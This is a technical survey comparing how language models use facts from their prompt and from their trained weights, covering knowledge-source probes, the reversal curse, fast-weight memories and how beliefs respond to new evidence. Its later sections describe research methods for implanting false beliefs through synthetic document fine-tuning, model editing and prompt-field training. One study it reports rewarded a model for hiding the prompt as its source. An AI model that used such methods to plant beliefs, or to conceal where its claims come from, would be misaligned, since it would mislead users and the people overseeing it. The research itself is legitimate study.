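A model might fail to report whether information came from its context or its training and still process the two differently. Researchers look for such differences with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations. Early work studied cases where the prompt contradicted the model's training. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) gave models such prompts and looked for activations associated with following the prompt or the trained answer. *Analysing the Residual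 Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) trained probes to predict which source Llama3-8B would use.

With a conflict in the prompt, though, a probe may detect how the model settles the conflict and not where the answer comes from. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided this by making only one source available at a time. They took Wikipedia passages and checked which names a model could supply without reading them. If the model knew a name, they deleted it from the passage, so that it had to come from the weights. If the model did not, they left it in. A linear probe then received a weighted average of the activations from all layers:

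p(from the weights) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the average, w and b are trained numbers, and σ turns the result into a probability. In three transformers with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the end of the name, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the passage scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so the passage's wording explains some, but not most, of the probe's performance.

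The probe could have been detecting familiarity, since every name in one group was familiar to the model and no name in the other was. Brink and colleagues tested this with facts that the model had learned in training and that the passage also stated. The probe attributed 87.1% of these answers to the passage, which a probe that detected only familiarity would not do. When the passage was irrelevant, it attributed 92% to the weights. Its accuracy fell to 72% when an unrelated passage contained the answer's exact words, so it is probably detecting, in part, whether the answer appears in the prompt.

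That is a problem for encoded text, which has no words in the prompt to detect. The probe also relies on activations from layers 10 to 24 of networks with 28 or 32 layers. Changing the last feed-forward layer leaves those activations unchanged for a given sequence of tokens. In the models that learned about Korvustre Wharf, such a probe could respond to the encoded sentence only through words that the model had already written.

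Other evidence also places the difference between sources in the middle and later layers. Fouilhé and colleagues converted each layer's activations into a provisional answer and found that the answer from the prompt and the answer from training separated clearly only in the second half of the network. *Who Asks, Who Answers* cut Qwen3.5-9B short after each of its 32 layers in turn. Scores on general-knowledge tests rose gradually with depth, while retrieval from the prompt stayed at chance until it jumped at a single attention layer, layer 19.

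Another approach is to delete passages from the prompt and measure how much the answer changes. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four methods of this general kind on three models fine-tuned on cybersecurity texts. Each test prompt mixed three passages from those texts with three that the model had never seen, and the methods had to label each passage as already in the weights or new. The best score was 0.52, while guessing gives 0.5.

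The firm's address shows why. If an adapter already contains Ghent, deleting the sentence about Ghent from the prompt hardly changes the answer, so that sentence gets a low score, as an irrelevant one would. The result shows that outside measurements of influence can miss the source when the same fact is in both the adapter and the prompt. It doesn't show that the activations lack the information, because nobody designed these methods to name a source, and Trinh and colleagues had to add a rule to turn the scores into labels.

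### The untested case of recurrent state

No published study appears to have tested whether one can tell which information in a recurrent state or a fast-weight matrix came from the context and which came from prior knowledge. The transformer probes don't settle this, because a state can mix the two kinds of information before anything reads it, as Sen Sharma and colleagues' work on Mamba suggested.

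The closest studies did not test whether a model can tell encoded context from prior knowledge. Airlangga and colleagues studied which positions in a list Mamba remembers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* copied a recurrent state from one prompt into another, which changed the dictionary entry the model looked up. The state therefore carries the target of the search, but all the entries in that experiment came from the prompt and none from prior knowledge.

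*DeltaTrace* (2026) is the closest to a usable tool. It traces an output of a Gated DeltaNet layer backward through every update of the memory, including the gates that control how much is kept and written, and gives each input token a positive or negative score. In principle, this could show that "Ghent" in an answer depends on a sentence 3,000 tokens earlier, even though the layer kept no copy of that sentence. But the method scores only input tokens. If the word "firm" in a question made the model recall Lyon from its weights, the method could credit "firm", and the trained association would not appear as a separate source.

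The experiment would not be hard to set up. Qwen3.5, the family that Wang and colleagues used, is a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. One could give the same model the same statement about Ghent in its prompt, in a recurrent state saved from an earlier session, or in its feed-forward weights, and train a probe to tell the three cases apart. One could also ask a model the two questions about Peru when it has only the saved state.

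## What can be inferred from stored information

A model may use a stored fact in only one way. For example, it may give the right city when asked where a firm's office is, but fail to name the firm when asked about the city. Researchers can measure how flexibly a model uses a fact, and in ordinary models this differs sharply between facts in the prompt and facts learned in training.

### The reversal curse

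In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". One of their datasets describes invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". A model trained only on sentences that put the name first cannot supply the name when given the description.

Swapping the two halves of a sentence does not always produce a fair test of reversal. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the reversed question has to use the proper inverse relation, and that the original fact has to support the answer. "The firm's office is in Ghent" is not enough to answer "Which firm has its office in Ghent?", because many firms have offices there. A fair version would ask which firm in the document has its office in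 Ghent, or use a detail unique to each firm, such as a registration number.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. They trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backward with the names left intact. This helped a great deal with reversals, but it works by supplying the direction missing from the original text.

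### The same facts in the prompt and in training

Berglund and colleagues noted briefly that models do better when the facts are in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested this systematically by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. On the celebrity dataset, the model had to choose which of four names matched a description. It was almost always right with the facts in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning.

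The fine-tuned model scored near zero, worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Its training data presented some celebrities only with the name first and others in both orders. Whatever the description, the model always favored names it had been trained to produce at the end of a sentence. The near-zero score therefore reflects this strong bias as well as a missing connection, and it somewhat exaggerates the gap.

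The prompt's advantage was smaller on other datasets. One of these compared made-up things, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to say whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that nonsense words make it harder for a model to reason over a long prompt.

They also tested syllogisms. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp, choosing among six possible statements. Fine-tuning did better than chance, though much worse than the prompt. Part of its success may come from word association, since training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" could make "All X include Z" more likely without any logical inference. For most other forms of syllogism, word association gives wrong answers.

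Fine-tuned models could even manage some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with invented ones and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. After fine-tuning on these articles, the model did better than chance on reversals. If the articles state that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the model can use the wings to infer that eagles are birds. Putting the articles in the prompt still gave better results on reversals and syllogisms, but it hardly helped when the only fact they contained about a category was which larger category it belonged to.

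The gap also closed when Lampinen and colleagues changed the training data. They gave a model the training set in its prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The resulting models often did as well as a model with the training set in its prompt, or better. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a small Qwen model first memorized a set of family relations. A second phase of training then raised its accuracy on reversed questions about mothers from 0 to 26%, including for facts left out of that phase.

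### Reasoning before answering

Another remedy is to let the model reason before answering. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, then used rewards for correct answers to train it to reason at length about those facts. On syllogisms, it did about as well as a model with the whole dataset in its prompt. The skill carried over to a second set of facts on which the model had not practiced reasoning. Adding written-out consequences of the first set to the training data did not help with the second.

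Reversals improved much less when the model had no other facts to reason from. Chaudhry and colleagues separate these strict reversals from cases like the eagles, where the model could reach the answer through other facts. On strict reversals, the reasoning model did far worse than a model with the facts in its prompt, but better than ordinary fine-tuning, which failed even with 16 attempts per question.

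The model's successes came from guessing and checking. Asked to name the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, it listed celebrities one at a time, recited each one's description and moved on if the description did not match. Each check went from name to description, the direction the model had learned. The method fails if the model omits the right name or recites a description wrongly. There were only 120 names to search, whereas finding the firm with a certain registration number might require trying millions.

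Training does not store a fact once, for use in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and make the model restore them. On the held-out celebrities, a BERT model, which reads text in both directions, answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly. Gemma 3 4B, trained to restore masked sentences, answered 45.0%. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy was close to zero. But when training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0% with both masking methods. The models could produce a name from a description only if training had made them do so, for that fact or for others.

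They also compared the models' internal activations for a fact and for its reverse, and found them far apart. A simple classifier could not reliably tell whether a step from one fact led to its reverse or to certain other facts. In Gemma, these other facts could be entirely unrelated, while in BERT they were mainly about the same entity. This suggests that the models store the two directions as separate entries, though the classifier could detect only linear relationships.

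### Reading a fast-weight matrix backward

A fast-weight matrix also stores a fact in one direction. Let f = (1, 0) stand for the firm and g = (0, 1) for Ghent, and use the same vectors as keys and values. Writing "firm → Ghent" gives the matrix

W = gfᵀ, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0)

The query f returns Wf = (0, 1), which is Ghent. The query g returns Wg = (0, 0), which is nothing. To get from Ghent to the firm, the layer would need the transpose, the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged:

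Wᵀ = fgᵀ, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0)

Now Wᵀg = (1, 0), the firm. So W contains all the information needed for the reversed question, but the layer computes only Wq and never Wᵀq. No cleverly chosen query gets around this. After a single write of v under k,

Wq = v(kᵀq)

and kᵀq is just a number. The query determines how strongly Ghent comes back, but the output can never be anything other than a multiple of Ghent.

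Trained weights show the same asymmetry in simple models. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) analyzes a model with one trained matrix and finds that training on a pair (x, y) raises the matrix entry from x to y but not the entry from y to x. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly prove that a simplified one-layer transformer trained in only one direction gives every candidate name the same score on a reversed question.

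One-way reading within a layer can't explain the difference between context and training, even though it seems to group fast weights with training. Ordinary attention is also one-way, since a query matches keys and gets back values, yet Gemini could reverse facts in its prompt almost perfectly.

### Why a deep network might still answer

A better explanation lies in what the model writes. When a model reads "The firm's office is in Ghent", its earlier layers can add information about the firm to the activations for the word "Ghent". Later layers can then store the association in both directions, for example in two heads or at two successive tokens. If both writes go into the same matrix, the result is

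W = gfᵀ + fgᵀ, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0)

and now f returns g and g returns f.

The slow weights can learn to make the second write because pretraining rewards good predictions of later text, and later sentences often mention things in a different order. Fine-tuning on the same sentence has no such effect. It makes "Ghent" more probable after words about the firm, but no part of the loss rewards predicting the firm from "Ghent". This agrees with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the model has to learn to predict the name.

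Storing a fact in both directions takes up more space in a fixed-size memory. If each fact needs two separate keys, a matrix can return only half as many unrelated facts exactly. A recurrent model has to allocate this space as it processes the document, before it receives a question. A key-value cache has no such limit, so if recurrent models do store both directions, their answers to reversed questions might start to fail on shorter documents than a transformer's.

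A deep network can also get around the problem by guessing and checking, as the reasoning models did. It can query W with one firm after another until the answer is Ghent.

A shared representation of each name could also link the two directions. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained standard transformers on facts in which each person or relation was a single trainable vector instead of a name made of tokens. The training data included some facts in both directions and others in only one. The models then ranked the right answer at or near the top on the missing directions, with average scores of 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always came first. Wang and Sun suggest that ordinary names cause problems because a model may represent a person differently when the name is in the input than when it is predicting the name, and because learning about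 one person can disturb what it has stored about another with a similar name.

Ma and colleagues found a simple way to connect the two roles. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no new information, and a pretrained model with a billion parameters then answered about half of the reversed questions correctly.

These explanations lead to different predictions for different designs. Mamba-2, delta-rule layers and other memories with learned keys and values could store a fact in both directions. TTT-E2E updates its weights with the next-token loss, which is the same one-way step as fine-tuning, although its outer loop might find starting weights that weaken the effect. An adapter made by context distillation should handle reversals if its training included reversed questions.

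None of this has direct support yet, because no one appears to have published a reversal test of facts held in a recurrent state, in weights trained at test time or in a generated adapter. Wang and colleagues named an invented wharf and asked for its registry code, but did not give the code and ask for the wharf. Their 197 statements would be enough for a first reversal test.

Evidence on deduction is also indirect. Doc-to-LoRA came fairly close to in-prompt performance on questions that combine facts from long documents. *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, 2026) examined its mistakes on single passages. The model scored 0.755 with the adapter and 0.882 with the passage in its prompt, on a 0-to-1 scale of word overlap with the right answer. When the model answered a question correctly from the prompt but missed it with the adapter, its wrong answer was the right answer to another question about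 the same passage 46% of the time, compared with 10% for a model without the document.

Although Derehag did not correct these figures for chance, they suggest that an adapter often contains the right facts but does not reliably connect them to the right questions. A model that confuses a firm's address with its founder's birthplace will also draw false conclusions from those facts.

### A common measure for context and weights

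A model can fail to answer because the information is missing or because it cannot use what it has. Chlon and Huang separate the two with a formula that applies to both the prompt and trained weights. They measure how many bits a memory saves on a question:

bits saved = log₂(probability of the right answer with the memory ÷ probability without it)

Raising the probability from 1/8 to 1/2, for example, saves two bits. Averaged over many cases, the saving is exactly

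bits saved = bits stored + prior repair − decoding loss

The bits stored are the information the memory contains about the answer. Prior repair is what the model can gain by correcting its general expectations, such as which answers are common. Even a context with no information about the particular question can provide it. Decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best prediction possible from the same memory.

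Suppose that a firm is equally likely to be in Lyon, Ghent, Porto or Turin. Without a document, the model gives these cities probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so encoding the firm's location takes 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits respectively, or 2.25 bits on average. With the correct probability of 1/4 for each city, it would take 2 bits, so the prior repair is 0.25 bits.

Now suppose the model reads a document that names the city, and its cache keeps the sentence. The cache then stores all 2 bits. If the model still gives the right city a probability of only 1/2, its decoding loss is 1 bit. The saving is 2 + 0.25 − 1 = 1.25 bits, which equals the drop from 2.25 bits to 1.

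By comparison, a small adapter might record only which of two pairs of cities contains the right one. It stores 1 bit, and if the model uses it perfectly, the right city again gets a probability of 1/2. In a hypothetical example of a reversed question, each of the four cities has one of four firms, and the model has learned every firm's city through fine-tuning. When asked which firm is in Ghent, it still gives each firm a probability of 1/4.

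| Memory and question | Bits stored | Prior repair | Decoding loss | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document in the cache, asked for the city | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Small adapter, asked for the city | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Fine-tuned weights, asked for the firm | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The cache and the adapter have the same score for different reasons. A better-worded question might help the model get another bit out of the cache, but no wording could recover the city from the adapter, which never stored it. In the last row, the weights contain everything needed, but the model can use none of it. On this account, the reversal curse is a decoding loss. Chlon and Huang argue that precise fine-tuning generally preserves the information in its data, so when a text also fits in the context window, fine-tuning on it and putting it in context differ mainly in decoding.

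They also describe how learning a text carries over to a question. For each bit that fine-tuning removes from the cost of predicting the text, it saves r bits on the question, with

r = (g_Q · g_D) / (g_D · g_D)

g_D is the gradient for the text and g_Q is the gradient for the question. Chlon and Huang give a fact and its reversal as a case in which these gradients are orthogonal, so r starts at zero. In the small matrices above, they are orthogonal because gfᵀ and fgᵀ change different entries. In a real network, r can change during training, and facts can support each other, as in the example of eagles and wings.

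### Where GPT-2's context fell short

The formula also gives a way to detect decoding loss in context. If the whole text fits in the window, the cache loses none of it, so fine-tuning can do better than prompting only where the model uses its cache poorly. The decoding loss in context is therefore at least as large as any advantage of fine-tuning.

Chlon and Huang applied this to the original GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. They either put four short passages of Shakespeare in its prompt or trained it for one step on each passage. On other passages of Shakespeare, the trained version saved 0.35 to 0.55 bits more per token, so the prompted version lost at least that much. This loss has little to do with memory for facts, because the new passages were independent of the old ones. They attribute it to a lack of prior repair in the prompted version, meaning that the prompt shifted GPT-2 less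 toward Shakespeare's language in general than training did.

How well GPT-2 could continue a 512-token document from a short cue depended on how much it had been trained on that document. With the document in its prompt, it needed 0.62 to 1.92 bits per token. With training instead, it needed 2.91 to 6.64 bits after one or four passes and 0.23 to 0.36 after sixteen.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

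From these comparisons, contextual and trained knowledge might seem to differ only in amount. Either can be larger, and the formula has no term for where the information is held. It applies equally to a recurrent state or a fast-weight matrix, which would count as one more memory with its own storage and decoding losses.

But the formula holds for any memory, including a notebook or a file of random numbers, because its proof only rearranges probabilities. As with the implied weight changes described earlier, this generality means the formula can't show that two particular memories are alike. It does show that their usefulness can be compared on one scale.

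The comparison also depends on the kind of question. Sixteen passes of training made GPT-2 better at continuing a document than the prompt did, but continuing a text uses it in the order the model learned it. On strict reversals, GPT-2 did much better with the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning regularly leaves a model unable to use what it learned in reverse, even when it is nearly perfect in the forward direction, and an average over both kinds of question would hide this.

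That pattern shows a difference in kind between reading a text and training on it, but the difference does not come from whether the information is kept in weights or in context. When Lampinen and colleagues added written-out reversals to the training data, models could answer reversed questions about as well from ordinary weights as from the prompt. What a model can infer from a stored fact therefore depends on how the fact was written, and a fast-weight model can write a fact in either way.

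## How beliefs from different sources respond to new evidence

Two models can give the same answer now but different answers after reading the same new evidence. Suppose one model has read records of 8 deliveries by a firm, 6 of them on time, and another has read records of 80, 60 of them on time. Each estimates a 0.75 chance that the next delivery will be on time. Then both read records of 5 more deliveries, all late.

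### Content and weight

The standard treatment of such cases, the beta-binomial model, keeps two counts, s for successes and f for failures. It predicts a success with probability s/(s + f), and each new case adds one to s or f. The five late deliveries therefore have very different effects:

6/8 = 0.75 becomes 6/13 = 0.46

60/80 = 0.75 becomes 60/85 = 0.71

The first model now expects the next delivery to be late, while the second has barely moved.

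Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief. Its weight is the number of new observations that the prediction is worth, here 8 or 80. To measure weight from the outside, they give a model m new observations and fit

prediction afterwards = c + aπ + Sκ

where π is the proportion of successes in the old evidence and κ the proportion in the new. The slope a measures how much of the old belief remains, S measures how strongly the new evidence counts, and the weight is w = m·a/S. For the first model above, a is 8/13 and S is 5/13, so w = 5 × 8/5 = 8.

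If a claim is either true or false and each piece of evidence has a known strength, a belief doesn't need a separate weight, because the next document changes odds of 20 to 1 for Ghent in the same way however those odds arose. Weight matters when a model has to estimate a rate or when the reliability of its sources is uncertain.

### Nine models and a coin

Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, on a coin of unknown bias. They set a model's belief through text in four ways: the full sequence of tosses, a summary of the number of heads, a source's report of the probability, or an instruction to assume a probability. In some models they also set the belief by changing the activations directly. They then added new tosses, usually sixteen, with either a quarter or three quarters heads.

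A sequence of 64 tosses and a summary of its counts are the same evidence, so a model should give them the same weight. Li and colleagues compared how six models responded to new tosses when the sequence and the summary had first led to almost the same estimate. In four models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the sequence. In a fifth, the estimate based on the sequence moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. The two estimates moved by about the same amount only in Qwen3-32B.

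The table shows the measured weight of 64 tosses, to which an ideal observer would give a weight of 64. The models gave either the probability of heads on the next toss or the expected number of heads in the next hundred.

| Model | Type | Next toss, sequence | Next toss, summary | Next hundred, sequence | Next hundred, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Transformer | 21 | 22 | 25 | 65 |
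| Qwen3-8B | Transformer | 32 | 13 | 40 | 56 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Transformer | 21 | 13 | 46 | 52 |
| Qwen3-32B | Transformer | 53 | 42 | 24 | 128 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Transformer | 24 | 13 | not readable | not readable |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Hybrid | 28 | 107 | 38 | 151 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Hybrid | 23 | 21 | 28 | 37 |
| Qwen3-235B | Transformer | 28 | 32 | 34 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Hybrid | 27 | 25 | 20 | 9 |

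Larger models came no closer to 64 than smaller ones, and the three hybrids, whose layers are mostly Gated DeltaNet, showed no common pattern. The weight a model gave the same evidence could also depend heavily on the question. Qwen3-32B gave a source's report the weight of 77 tosses when asked about the next hundred tosses, but only 5.5 when asked about the next toss.

To explain this, Li and colleagues propose that the models estimate the amount of evidence afresh from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count. To test this in Llama-3.1-8B, they hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from everything after the sequence. The activations for the last 16 tosses could still have carried a running count, because the model had processed those tosses with the first 48 in view. But the weight fell from 14.4 to 4.2, and the prediction's dependence on the sequence fell in about the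 same proportion.

Writing the counts down restored the weight that models gave to the tosses. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were presented as a sequence or a summary. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes miscounted, and its answer matched the count it had written in 179 of the 183 cases where the error made a difference. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64, although Claude's reasoning could not be switched off. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55 to 73% of the weight it gave the sequence.

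### Changing a belief through activations

Activation steering adds a vector to a network's activations to push the model toward some behavior. The odds formula of Bigelow and colleagues, described at the outset, also covers steering, which they treat as a change in the prior odds. In full, it is

log odds = b + am + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log odds, m is the strength of the steering and N is the number of examples. The number α makes each example count for less than the one before. They fitted it to Llama-3.1-8B, with personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and also tested two other small transformers.

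The formula predicts when a model will switch. If b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, N examples contribute √N to the log odds, so the model reaches even odds after 16 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers this to 4 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 36. Across the real personalities, predicted and actual switching points correlated at 0.97.

Under this formula, two states that give the same answer can also respond differently to the same new evidence. With the same numbers, 16 examples without steering give even odds, and so does steering that adds 4 to the log odds with no examples. Four more examples add 0.47 to the log odds in the first case and 2 in the second, raising the probabilities to 0.62 and 0.88. However, Bigelow and colleagues used only examples that supported the new personality, so their fit does not show how either state would respond to contrary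 evidence.

Li and colleagues tested contrary evidence after adding a vector once, at the last few tosses of a sequence. The vector was the average difference between activations for sequences with many heads and sequences with few. In two 8-billion-parameter transformers, it shifted the prediction at least about as much as a real difference in the tosses would. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the shift remained in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B, whereas real sequences kept 42 to 43% of their effect. An unrelated passage of the same length, about a library, did not weaken the shift, so the new tosses caused the loss.

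In the hybrid Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, 40% of the shift survived the new tosses when the vector covered sixteen positions, compared with 29% for a real sequence. One possible reason is that the recurrent layers absorbed the altered activations into their state, whereas a transformer attends to the original tosses. In tests with four altered positions, the library passage also cut the shift in this model to about 60%, as one would expect of a fading memory. But this is a single model from a newer generation than the other two, and Li and colleagues caution that its architecture may not be the cause.

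A belief's weight was much harder to install than its content. In the hybrid, adding the average difference between long and short sequences to a short sequence left its weight at 2 to 3 tosses, compared with 21 for a real long sequence.

### Changing a trained position by conversation

Tests by Geng and colleagues give reason to doubt that a trained belief has enormous weight, even though training supplies far more text than any conversation. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed its stated position on 54.7% of moral and safety questions. Stated positions mostly changed in the early rounds, while behavior kept changing as the conversation went on.

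Reading without any attempt at persuasion had a smaller effect. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts by or about political figures, the largest shift among six models. When the models researched the same subjects online, none changed its position on more than 10.8% of the questions, perhaps because the research software collected only short excerpts.

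Geng and colleagues also masked the sentences most closely related to each question. With 200 of them masked, Grok 4 still shifted in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts, the same share as with the full text. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than specific information. Yet the 200 sentences alone also produced a shift in 90% of cases, so either part of the text was enough to shift Grok 4 as often as the full text did.

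These percentages measure changes in content. The tests do not show whether a model abandoned a position because the arguments outweighed its training or because it was going along with the other speaker. They do show that training alone does not make a stated position resistant to change during a conversation.

### Facts trained into the weights

A direct comparison has to put the same claim into a prompt and into the weights, then challenge both. Slocum and colleagues did this with 24 false claims and Llama 3.3 70B. For the prompt, they had another model write 20 persuasive versions and used the most effective one. For the weights, they used either AlphaEdit, the surgical method mentioned earlier, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents.

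Prompting and fine-tuning both led the model to use the claims in practical tasks and distant inferences. To challenge these beliefs, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted beliefs often collapsed, but beliefs from fine-tuning mostly survived, and the fine-tuned model sometimes tried to persuade the other model that the claim was true.

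More reasoning did not weaken the false beliefs either. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B kept them about as often when it reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens, with instructions to look for contradictions, as when it answered at once.

The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. How robust such a belief is depends on the kind of question, even though the belief is in the weights throughout.

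Beliefs from AlphaEdit also failed when challenged, although its changes are as permanent as those of fine-tuning, so storing a belief in the weights is not enough to make it withstand challenge. Fine-tuning differed in the variety of its documents, which supported the claim from many angles. A prompt supplies far less text and leaves the original belief intact in the weights, so the model can revert to it. Comparing prompting with fine-tuning therefore does not isolate the effect of where a belief is stored.

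The model's internal representations also did not predict which beliefs it would keep. A probe trained to separate true from false statements classified most of the claims as true after either prompting or fine-tuning, although the model abandoned the prompted ones more easily. A stricter probe, tested on Llama 3.1 8B, still identified most of the fine-tuned falsehoods, but it missed all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of five about earlier events.

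A model can also store a fact firmly without using it in a task. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes models that answered direct questions about a trained fact correctly but ignored it in later tasks. Making the training documents resemble those tasks helped. For example, a general statement that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not affect how a model rewrites code, while documents about the specific programming language might.

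The robustness of a belief also doesn't show that it has good evidence behind it. In *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), models fine-tuned on documents that flagged a claim as false came to believe the claim. The same happened with claims labeled as fiction, and the effect appeared in every model tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. Mayne and colleagues found that models can learn to include the negation, but this solution is unstable under further training. An ideal observer would treat such a document as no evidence for the claim, or as evidence against it.

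### Training a model to believe its prompt

If location does not explain robustness, it should be possible to make a prompted belief more robust without training on the claim itself. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried this with Qwen3-8B in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a marked field before each document. This taught the model to write as if the field's contents were true. They then put new false facts in the field and counted an answer as belief only if it followed the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source.

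On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000, partly because the model stopped naming its source. In a smaller experiment, the original model followed the false fact in 30% of its answers, but only 8% of its answers did so without citing the prompt. After training on 40 facts with 500 documents each, the model followed the false fact in 57% of its answers, and 32% did so without citing the prompt.

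The trained model used new facts in distant inferences nearly as often as models fine-tuned on each fact separately, except when the facts concerned events after its original training data ended. When challenged, it abandoned the facts less often than the original model with a prompt, but more often than the separately trained models. Further reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for not mentioning the prompt, made it hold out longer when users pushed back, but it remained less resistant than the separately trained models. This reward closely matched the measure of belief, so the improvement may partly reflect the model learning not to mention the prompt.

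Sutradhar and Roger therefore also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's middle layers. These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact from the prompt, and rarely when the trained model did. So the new fact stayed in the context, and training changed only how the model treated facts from that source. The slow weights of a fast-weight model could learn a similar policy, for instance by making larger writes for some kinds of text than for others.

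### Evidence weight in a recurrent memory

No published study appears to have run these tests on a recurrent state or fast-weight matrix by itself. Bigelow and colleagues, Slocum and colleagues, and Sutradhar and Roger all used transformers. Geng and colleagues tested complete commercial and open models without examining where in the model a belief was held. The three hybrids in the coin experiments had the tosses in their key-value caches as well as in their recurrent states. Li and colleagues copied activations from a long sequence into a short one, but did not copy a recurrent state. They leave fine-tuned beliefs to future work and propose comparing two models trained to make the same prediction, one on examples and the other directly on the probability.

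The update rules suggest what to expect. In the delivery example, suppose one matrix stores every outcome under the same unit-length key, with (1, 0) for on time and (0, 1) for late. The additive rule leaves (6, 2) after 8 deliveries and (60, 20) after 80. If later layers read only the proportion, both states give 0.75. Five late deliveries change the states to (6, 7) and (60, 25), which give 0.46 and 0.71, exactly as in the beta-binomial model. The additive rule preserves the weight of evidence here because it strengthens whatever the text repeats, which is a fault when an address changes.

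A decay gate limits that weight. If the gate keeps 99% of the state at each delivery, 80 deliveries count as much as about 55 would without decay, and a history of any length counts as much as 100 at most.

The delta rule, which overwrites old values, can lose the weight altogether. Suppose that both states return 0.75 and every write has a strength of 0.1. Five late deliveries reduce either one to

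0.75 × 0.9⁵ = 0.44

By Li and colleagues' measure, each belief carries the weight of about 7 deliveries, whether it was formed from 8 or 80. A layer could avoid this by writing more weakly as evidence accumulates, but then another part of the model would have to count the deliveries.

Ordinary attention does not guarantee a better response to new evidence. Li and colleagues read the probability of the next toss directly, without asking for an estimate. In Qwen3-8B, a pure transformer, a sequence carried the weight of only 3 to 7 tosses, whether it contained 8 tosses or 64. In the hybrid Qwen3.8-27B, the weight rose from 2.5 to 21 tosses over the same range, staying at roughly a third of the sequence's length.

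## The argument that no principled line remains, and the replies

In a frozen transformer, a fact from training and a fact from the prompt differ in six ways at once. Newer designs pull those features apart. A sentence from a user's document can end up in a weight matrix, or in a file that outlasts the conversation and works in any number of copies. One might conclude that there are no longer two kinds of belief:

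1. A model can hold information from its context in a form that works exactly as weights do.
2. Beliefs that work the same way are of the same kind.
3. So contextual and trained beliefs differ only in degree or by convention.

The premises don't support the full conclusion. Premise 1 covers only some information from context, so the argument shows at most that some contextual beliefs are of the same kind as trained ones. A sentence in an ordinary cache could still be of a different kind. The full conclusion follows only if premise 1 covers every way of storing context, including the cache.

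### How far context can work as weights

For fast-weight designs, the first premise is easy to defend. Linear attention uses its matrix just as an ordinary layer uses a trained one, and TTT-E2E changes matrices learned in pretraining. The terminology no longer separates weights from state either. Tandon and colleagues describe TTT-E2E as updating its weights, while *Anchor* (2026), a paper on retrieval from long texts, describes the same step as updating the recurrent state.

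*Anchor* also describes linearization, in which engineers replace a trained transformer's softmax attention with a more efficient layer and reuse the remaining weights. This lets them change how the model stores its context while keeping most of what it learned in training.

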